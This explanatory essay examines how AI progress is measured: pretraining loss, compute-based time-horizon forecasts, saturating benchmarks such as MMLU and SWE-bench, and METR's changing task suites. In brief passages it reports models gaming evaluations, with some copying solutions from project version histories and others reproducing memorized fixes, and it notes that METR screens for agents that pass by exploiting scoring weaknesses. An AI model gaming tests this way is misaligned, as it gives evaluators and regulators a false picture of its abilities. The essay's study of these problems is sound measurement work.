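Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it measures a result of training instead of an input. Before each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

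A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's test was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent at a loss of 0.76.

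Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. He argues that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data, and that the other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and backed using it to set common limits on how capable AI may become. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Altman and Brockman didn't propose a first limit or specify who would check compliance, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

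Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it misses reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists his figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
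| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. The index is Anthropic's, but GPT-4.5 also ranks below o1 and o3 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues.

Kaplan also objects that developers could change the number by organising training differently or changing the test's format. And a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He favours combining several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

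Each company measures loss on its own private code, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable, not the values (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The measure can also change within one company. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so switching to a tokenizer that produces them can raise the loss per token even if the model is no worse. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI concedes that its test text is small.

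If the chart is roughly right, the link between loss and capability weakened after GPT-4 and may now be strengthening. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while reinforcement learning and longer reasoning made the models much more capable. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have seen almost no progress in that period. The loss began to fall steeply in 2026.

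These are good reasons not to use loss as the only limit, but loss still has an advantage over training compute. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A better training method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same. Mowshowitz adds that regulators can learn a lot from one company's successive models, even if they can't yet compare companies.

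### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues connect compute to METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given probability. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They asked how much this growth would slow if companies could no longer expand their compute as quickly.

In their model, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, so Y = F(AC) for some function F. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

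$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

With a positive β, progress gets harder as algorithms get better. A can then keep growing at a constant rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, which requires

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E.$$

Let γ be the percentage increase in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Growth in the horizon is then γ times the growth in effective compute:

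$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A) = \gamma\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E\right).$$

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, both grow at the same rate g, and

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g.$$

The observed growth rates of horizon and compute were both roughly constant, so γ must have been constant too. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

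To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose algorithms are nearly the same at every size. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, and 95 percent once they adjusted for inefficient training. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. But they inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat at the top of the range.

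Their rate of algorithmic progress comes from the same equation. They divide horizon growth by γ to get the growth in effective compute, then subtract the growth in training compute, which leaves the 3.5-fold annual gain. Like Moore's "cleverness", this gain is a remainder, so it includes the errors in the other estimates.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the existing trend suggests. At 80 percent reliability, the slowdown would delay the same milestone by seven years. Both delays would be longer if the gains from compute keep levelling off.

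Kaplan's account doesn't obviously contradict the model. He gives most of the credit to algorithms but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In the model, too, about half of the growth in effective compute comes from algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. Small training runs are therefore compatible with proportional growth as long as a company's total research compute keeps growing.

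The disclosure does cast doubt on the data, though. If outside estimates had drifted upward over three years to four times the true values, training compute would have grown more slowly than they suggest, and the remainder, the 3.5-fold efficiency gain, would become 5.6-fold. This is only an illustration, since Whitfill and colleagues used models from several companies and earlier years. Ho and colleagues' estimates would shift in the same direction. As Costa found, few systems have both compute and horizon data, so a few wrong estimates could matter a great deal.

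The assumption of constant shares may also be wrong. If training runs stopped growing while experiments continued to expand, then under the model's estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, horizon growth would fall by about half even though total research compute was still rising quickly. Anthropic hasn't said how fast its training compute or total compute has grown, so its disclosure doesn't establish whether this has happened.

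The model also treats experimental compute, not researchers' labour, as the only input to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version that included human researchers. In that version, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, so leaving out human labour changes the result little. But McCandlish expects that progress may speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. Whitfill and colleagues assume no such feedback loop and say the model would no longer apply once one began.

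Some evidence already points against constant growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in Epoch's capability index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40 percent that October. Faster horizon growth is consistent with a constant γ only if effective compute also grew faster. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up once, by a factor of about two, when each company began large-scale reinforcement learning, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. If that change in training methods caused the speedup, a forecaster who fits γ across it would mistake part of a one-off gain for a permanent return on compute.

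## Benchmarks that are replaced when models master them

A benchmark score can't exceed 100 percent, whereas training compute has no upper limit. Most questions on a new benchmark are usually too hard for current models, so scores start near what guessing would give. They then climb steeply for a few years and level off just below the maximum, where the differences between models could be noise. At that point the benchmark has saturated, and researchers write a harder one.

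*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this cycle in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam on subjects from genetics to international law. In 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent and GPT-3 scored 43.9, compared with 25 for guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023, GPT-4o 88.7 in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

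A standard curve from testing theory produces the same pattern. If c is the score from guessing, d the highest attainable score and a the model's ability relative to the middle of the test, then

$$\text{score} = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

With c = 25 and d = 93, a model whose ability rises from −4 to 4 in four equal steps scores 26, 33, 59, 85 and 92 percent, for gains of 7, 26, 26 and 7 points. The model improves at a constant rate, but someone who extrapolated from the first half would expect a breakthrough, and someone who looked only at the second half would report a stall.

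### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced a successor to MMLU in *MMLU-Pro* (June 2024). They ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped every question that more than four answered correctly, which removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions. They then added harder problems from a science and engineering website and two collections of university-level problems. The mix varies by subject, with 93 percent of the engineering questions coming from the website and all the law, history and philosophy questions coming from MMLU.

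The number of options per question also rose, from four to as many as ten. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra options, which were meant to be wrong, and human experts then removed more than 2,000 options that turned out to be correct. Questions now have 9.5 options on average, so random guessing scores about 11 percent instead of 25. The experts also found 350 MMLU questions with the wrong answer marked as correct.

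A question still counts as either right or wrong. In the standard procedure, the prompt includes five worked examples, the model writes out its reasoning, and a program searches the text for the chosen letter. If the program finds no letter, it picks an option at random.

| Model, mid-2024 | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Points gained by reasoning, MMLU | Points gained by reasoning, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
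| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 63.7% | −0.2 | 15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.4% | 55.7% | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7% | 35.4% | −3.9 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.4% | 33.7% | −3.6 | 6.7 |

The last two columns compare written reasoning with direct answers. Reasoning hardly helps on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, but it helps a lot on MMLU-Pro. So besides being harder, MMLU-Pro measures a somewhat different ability. If a company taught its models to reason better, their scores would rise much more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

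MMLU-Pro scores depend less on how the instructions are worded than MMLU scores do. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable wordings, scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU and about 2 on MMLU-Pro.

MMLU-Pro lasted little more than two years. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* leaderboard with 92.4 percent on September 1, 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Humanity's Last Exam, another successor, was already in use, and its top score rose from 13.4 percent at its release in early 2025 to 44.7 percent by April 2026, according to Lee.

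### From SWE-bench to its successors

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task gives the model a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it was before programmers fixed the problem. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade the change. To succeed, it has to pass all of these tests, some of which check that the problem is gone and others that everything else still works.

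Some SWE-bench tests rejected correct solutions, so in August 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of them. The model had not improved, but this was about twice its score on the original benchmark with the same agent software (the program that lets a model run commands and see the results).

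By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem report.

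OpenAI also found that answers had leaked into training data. It used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized answers. Each reproduced the original fix or the wording of the bug report for at least some tasks. On another task, the tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

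Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0 percent in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), although no model could score above 83.6 percent if all 82 flawed tasks were impossible. It failed only 25 tasks, so it passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have memorized the solutions or inferred from the surrounding code what the tests required, or the reviewers may have been too strict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but mentions an earlier estimate that only 5 to 10 percent of its tasks contained errors.

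OpenAI recommended that developers switch to *SWE-Bench Pro*, a test from Scale AI (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines. *SWE-Bench Pro* excludes such small fixes, and its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. It also adds three programming languages. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public. To discourage developers from training on the open-source code, the team chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a work based on the code to release it under the same licence.

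The scoring method stayed the same, but people rewrote the task descriptions and added requirements and the names that the tests expect. Without these additions, GPT-5 solved 8.4 percent of the tasks instead of 25.9 percent.

SWE-Bench Pro soon had the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

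In November 2026, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) introduced a test of 100 tasks in 11 languages, 76 of which remain secret. The typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Unlike its predecessors, the test gives partial credit.

| Test | Date | Top or reported score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | 74.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | 80.9% |
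| SWE-bench Verified | June 2026 | 95.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | September 2025 | 23.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | Eight months later | 80.3% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | November 2026 | 67.3% |

Tests that reject correct solutions lower the highest score a model can reach, so progress seems to level off too early. Leaked answers raise scores, and they make progress look faster if later models have seen more of them. Tests that accept incomplete solutions also raise scores.

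The designer of a successor benchmark partly determines its starting score. Pigott selected the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the 67.3 percent score isn't evidence of a fall from 95 percent. Selecting tasks this way can also exaggerate later progress. Models fail some tasks by bad luck, and a designer who keeps the tasks they failed includes too many of these. The same models would score somewhat higher on a second attempt without having improved.

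### When only the procedure changes

A score can also change when the tasks stay the same, because the people running the test choose the model's tools, its agent software, and its limits on attempts and tokens. Epoch AI judges that the agent software determines performance on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's abilities do.

Deng and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 on the 731 public tasks with the same agent software under two sets of limits. It solved 17.6 percent with limits of 50 turns and $2 per task, and 42.7 percent with 250 turns and no cost cap. (The paper mentions only the 50-turn limit. The settings for the higher score come from the leaderboard in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*.) Under the tighter limits, in 56 percent of the failures the team analysed, the run ended before the model submitted a solution.

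GPT-5's score rose from 25.9 percent under the tight limits to 41.8 percent under the loose ones. It was 8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 under the tight limits and 1 point behind under the loose ones, though that 1-point gap is well within the margin of error. An earlier copy of the leaderboard gives GPT-5 only 36.3 percent under the loose limits, so its gain is less certain.

The reported rise from 23.3 to 80.3 percent starts from a figure that matches a run of GPT-5 under the tight limits. With the looser limits, the trend would have started at about 42 percent and the gain would have been 38 points instead of 57. So perhaps a third of the reported progress came from the change in procedure. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* has a similar break, because its five highest scores, up to 61.5 percent, come from different agent software than the older ones.

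McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute studied procedure more systematically in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic 10 to 1,000 times the usual token budget on five benchmarks. They also let the models submit repeatedly and, in half the runs, told them whether each answer was correct. Scores on several tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. Feedback mattered most on that exam and on SWE-Bench Pro.

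Newer models usually reached higher scores with large token budgets, so a small fixed budget can hide some of the progress between generations. A budget that grows over time exaggerates progress, because the scores reflect extra tokens as well as better models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting scores against compute used and comparing generations over the same range. This addresses budget effects well, but a forecaster still has to decide which budget resembles actual use. For instance, feedback on whether an answer is correct is rarely available outside a test.

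Some evaluators now control the testing procedure more tightly. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety runs every model with the same agent software. Epoch AI upgraded its software, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It retested key models, and its default chart shows only results from after the upgrade.

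Some differences in procedure have little effect on scores. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of Verified's 500 tasks, and Epoch AI uses 484. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the other 16 would change one model's score by only 0.1 points.

### Linking an old test to a new one

To continue a trend on a new test, an analyst has to know how its scores relate to the old ones. The usual first step is to take systems that have scores on both tests and fit a straight line:

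$$g(\text{new}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(\text{old}) + \text{error}.$$

Here g is the scale the analyst uses for the scores, such as plain percentages. The intercept α reflects how much harder or easier the new test is, and the slope β scales the measured rate of progress. If β is 1, the new test shifts every score by the same amount, and the analyst can remove the shift. If β is 1.3, an improvement of 10 units on the old test becomes 13 on the new one, so a chart that switches tests without a correction will show progress speeding up by 30 percent.

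The result depends on the scale. A common alternative to percentages is the logit,

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. In logits, going from 80 to 90 percent is as large a gain as going from 50 to 69.

Costa linked MMLU to MMLU-Pro using six systems with scores on both. The slope is 1.312 in percentages and 0.976 in logits, so measured progress speeds up by almost a third after the switch in percentages but hardly changes in logits. Two other scales gave slopes of 1.043 and 1.984. The five models in the table above give almost the same slopes as Costa's six systems, 1.34 in percentages and 0.99 in logits.

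The percentage link gives an impossible score when an analyst extends it to newer models. Between GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5.1, the score on MMLU-Pro rose by almost 20 points. With a slope of 1.312 MMLU-Pro points per MMLU point, this corresponds to 15 points on MMLU, which would put Claude Fable 5.1 at 104 percent.

The same calculation in logits gives 97 percent, which is below 100 but still above the 93 that MMLU's faulty questions allow. Ordinary logits also treat 0 percent as the bottom of the scale, although guessing gives 25 percent on one test and 11 on the other. If an analyst first rescales the five models' scores so that guessing counts as zero and 93.5 percent on MMLU counts as full marks, the slope in logits falls to about 0.74, and progress appears to slow down after the switch. Depending on the scale, a reasonable analyst could therefore find a speedup, no change or a slowdown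 in the same scores.

Six systems is also a very small sample. Costa's 95 percent interval for the logit slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and with this sample he could reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25 percent. He estimates that an analyst would need about 23 systems with both scores to detect a difference of 10 percent, or 31 for a similar link between two versions of METR's time horizon. These estimates assume equally noisy data and an equally wide spread of scores, so choosing systems that cover the whole range would help.

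Costa's regression also treats the old scores as exact, so random errors in them make the estimated slope too low. The bias is worst near saturation, where the leading models' scores differ by little more than these errors.

### What Costa found in the public record

Costa first tried to forecast AI milestones from public data, but concluded that the data would not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. He instead published an audit of the data, covering 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to August 12, 2026.

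| What the record contains | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 27 | 35 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Training compute is comparatively well documented for open-weight systems, whose trained networks anyone can download, but none of those in the sample has a time horizon. The closed systems have horizons, but most companies keep their compute secret, and Costa found no estimate for any closed system released in 2026. A forecaster can therefore relate compute to horizons in only seven cases, clustered in time. A line through them can look smooth even if algorithms, data or test procedures caused much of the change.

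The gaps also aren't random, because companies decide what to disclose, and they have disclosed less for recent closed models. A forecaster who fills in the missing values as if they resembled the known ones is assuming that these decisions are unrelated to the values.

The record also depends heavily on one source. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 (73.2 percent) come from METR's time horizon programme. By a standard index of concentration, the results are no more diverse than if they came from 1.85 sources of equal size. The 52 results share many tasks and the same fitting method, so an error in either could affect all of them. Costa warns against treating them as independent confirmations.

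These percentages describe Costa's sample, which he calls an audit sample and not a census. He chose systems that were needed for his planned analysis of compute and capability or were historically important, and he lists four known omissions. A record assembled to study time horizons was bound to contain a lot of METR's work, so the 73 percent doesn't measure METR's share of AI testing in general. His selection is less likely to explain the shortage of systems with both kinds of data, because he was looking for those systems. Companies may have much better records, but outside forecasters can't use them.

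### Methods from school exams and price statistics

School testing programmes use a method called equating to link new exams to old ones. Two groups take different versions of an exam that share some questions, called anchor items. Suppose both groups get 60 percent of the anchor items right, but one averages 70 percent on the old version and the other 64 percent on the new one. The groups seem equally able, so the new version is about 6 points harder, and the testers can correct for that.

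Linking two versions of a test through anchor items works only if both versions measure the same ability equally reliably and the anchor items are as hard for one group as for the other. Test conditions have to match, and the link should hold for every kind of test taker. Testers also need large samples, which exam boards get from their thousands of candidates.

AI benchmarks rarely meet these conditions. MMLU-Pro contains thousands of questions from MMLU, which could have served as anchor items, but most now have ten options instead of four. Public questions also get easier once their answers leak into training data, which gives later models an advantage unrelated to ability. There are few leading models, and those from one company often share data and methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated test takers.

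The switch from SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified is an exception, because all 500 Verified tasks come from the original set. Anyone with the task-by-task results of an old run can calculate its exact Verified score, at least under the old grading software. The same method won't work for the next switch, to SWE-Bench Pro, because its public tasks come from different projects.

Costa recommends choosing panels of systems or questions in advance to link successive tests. Open-weight models are especially suitable because anyone can run the same version again years later, whereas a company can withdraw or alter a closed model. But Costa's open-weight systems have no METR horizons, so a panel for that measure would have no existing data to build on.

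Price statisticians have a similar problem when shops stop selling a product. They can't compare last year's laptop directly with this year's better one, so they build a chained index. They measure how prices changed for goods sold in two consecutive periods, do the same for the next pair of periods with an updated set of goods, and multiply the results. If the old set rose 10 percent in price in the first year and the updated set rose 5 percent in the second, the index rises by 15.5 percent. Any difference in price level between the two sets doesn't affect the index.

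An analyst can chain test scores in the same way, adding gains in logits instead of multiplying price changes. From GPT-3 to GPT-4o, MMLU scores rose 2.3 logits in nearly four years, or about 0.6 a year. From GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5.1, MMLU-Pro scores rose 1.5 logits in a little over two years, or about 0.7 a year. GPT-4o has scores on both tests, which links the two periods. Progress looks steady on the chained measure, but on MMLU alone it looks nearly stalled after 2024.

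That conclusion is fragile because it assumes a slope of 1, meaning that a one-logit gain on one test corresponds to a one-logit gain on the other, and the slope of 0.74 above contradicts this. Vals AI also may not have tested Claude Fable 5.1 the way Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o. Chaining the tests requires running the same models on both under identical conditions, preferably while both tests still separate strong models from weak ones. By the time researchers replace a saturated test, it no longer separates the strongest models from one another.

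The hedonic method of adjusting computer prices for quality is even harder to apply to benchmarks, because it relies on what buyers pay, and benchmark answers have no market price. Price indexes also weight products by how much people spend on them, whereas SWE-bench Verified gives a two-line correction the same weight as a task that would take an engineer several hours. The time a skilled person would need for a task could serve as a substitute for its price.

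## Task time horizons and their changing test suites, 2025 to 2026

To calculate time horizons, METR grades each task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. Human time has no maximum, so METR can in principle add harder tasks without starting a new trend line. It has done this twice since it published the first horizons in March 2025. After the first change, the same models had different horizons and the trend line was steeper.

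### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a dashboard updated as METR tests new models, describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

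The people timed on each task have never seen it before. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says that someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a newcomer two hours. It doesn't measure how long the AI works, which is usually several times less.

Next, METR connects the model to agent software, adjusts the setup on a small, separate set of tasks, and runs the agent about six times on every task in the suite. Each run passes or fails. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a weakness in the scoring.

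METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the agent's chance of success p on a task that takes people a time t:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The fit has two parameters for each model. The first, h, is the 50 percent time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The second, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because some tasks are variants of one another, METR groups the suite into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of four tasks has a total weight of two.

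To find the horizon at any other success rate p, METR solves the equation for t:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose an agent attempts five half-hour tasks and five eight-hour tasks, six times each. It passes 24 of the 30 short runs (80 percent) and 6 of the 30 long ones (20 percent). The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while the tasks get 16 times longer, so β is 1. The 50 percent horizon is halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(0.5 × 8) = 2 hours. The 80 percent horizon is a quarter of that, or 30 minutes.

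| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Now suppose METR finds that people need only four hours for the long tasks. The agent's results haven't changed, but its 50 percent horizon falls from 120 minutes to 85.

A 50 percent horizon describes an agent's average success on tasks of that length, and its odds on a single task can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. The fitted curve assumes that difficulty for the AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) relaxes that assumption in a refit of METR's data.

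### The first trend line

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that AI agents' task time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. If the trend continued, in under five years agents would be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

The suite behind this result, TH1.0, combined three collections of tasks. HCAST supplied tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench supplied a few long research problems in which the agent has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program. SWAA supplied very short software tasks, some of which take a person only seconds.

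METR needed the short tasks because a model as weak as GPT-2 would fail nearly everything else. As a result, the horizons of the oldest models depend mostly on SWAA, and those of newer models mostly on HCAST and RE-Bench. The only common scale for the three collections is how long their tasks take humans, so even the first trend line assumed that a minute of one kind of work is comparable to a minute of another.

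METR used TH1.0 until November 2025, by which time it covered 33 models. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, but 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024. The trend had apparently sped up before METR changed any tasks.

### What changed in TH1.1

In January 2026, METR released TH1.1. It removed 15 of the 170 tasks, mostly because they were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored, and revised another 53. It also added 73 tasks from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks, for a total of 228. At the same time, METR switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

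METR changed the test suite to measure strong models more precisely. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model at the time, the upper end of the 95 percent interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 before, and the lengths of the others were estimated.

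METR tested 14 models on the new suite and compared the trends.

| Models included | Doubling time, TH1.0 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth rate, TH1.1 relative to TH1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (TH1.0 values for the oldest models) | 1.00 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.26 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.23 |

(METR describes progress since 2023 as 20 percent more rapid on the new suite. That is roughly how much the doubling time fell. The number of doublings per year rose by 26 percent.)

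The table separates the effect of newer models from the effect of the new suite, which a single headline figure would combine. The TH1.0 column uses the same suite throughout, so the fall in doubling time from 196 to 109 days reflects faster progress among newer models. Each row covers a single period, so the difference between its columns comes mainly from the new suite, although the two sets of models overlap but are not identical. Growth is 1.9 doublings a year on the original line and 4.1 on the TH1.1 line since 2024. About two thirds of that increase was already visible on the old suite, and the other third appeared when METR changed the suite.

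The individual models show how the line became steeper.

| Model | Horizon on TH1.0 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

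The old models' horizons fell and the new models' rose, so mixing versions can mislead even when comparing just two models. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on TH1.0 and 1.5 times on TH1.1, but dividing its TH1.1 figure by GPT-5's TH1.0 figure gives 2.3.

METR also tested whether the new software was responsible. It ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, and the results hardly differed. For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon from 94 to 116 minutes, and adding the new software raised it only to 119. For GPT-4o, the horizon went from 9 minutes to 6 and then to 5. On the old tasks, the software seemed to matter more for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon, for example, was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, but the intervals around both figures are wide.

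METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It thought the better suite was worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated", so by its own account this change of instrument was also a small redefinition of the metric. METR announced the change and published both sets of results, so outsiders can measure the effect using a comparison that Moore's readers did not have in 1975.

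The new doubling time since 2023 lies inside the old estimate's 95 percent interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR points out, this is only limited reassurance, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

The time horizon trend from 2019 still has an average doubling time of 196 days because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Retesting them would have required substantially different agent software, so METR combined their TH1.0 values with the new ones. The resulting line fits slightly less well than before. A reader who checked only the long-run doubling time would conclude that changing the test suite had made no difference.

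### The slope between the two versions

Costa linked TH1.0 to TH1.1 the same way he linked his two exams, using seven models with horizons on both suites. The slope of the log horizon on TH1.1 against the log horizon on TH1.0 is 1.206 (95 percent interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old scale appears as about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If the horizon doubles every seven months on TH1.0, it appears to double every 7/1.206 = 5.8 months on TH1.1 for the same models, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.9 months.

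This slope accounts for most of the difference METR found. Multiplying TH1.1's doubling times by 1.206 gives 158 days for the trend since 2023 and 107 days for the trend since 2024, close to the 165 and 109 that METR measured on the old suite.

But the estimate depends on very few models. Leaving out one model at a time gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, and a sample this small would detect a difference of the observed size only 63 percent of the time. METR's January figures for the seven models in the table above give a slope of about 1.26. Costa collected his data in August, after METR had lowered its estimates for recent models, which may explain why his slope is smaller.

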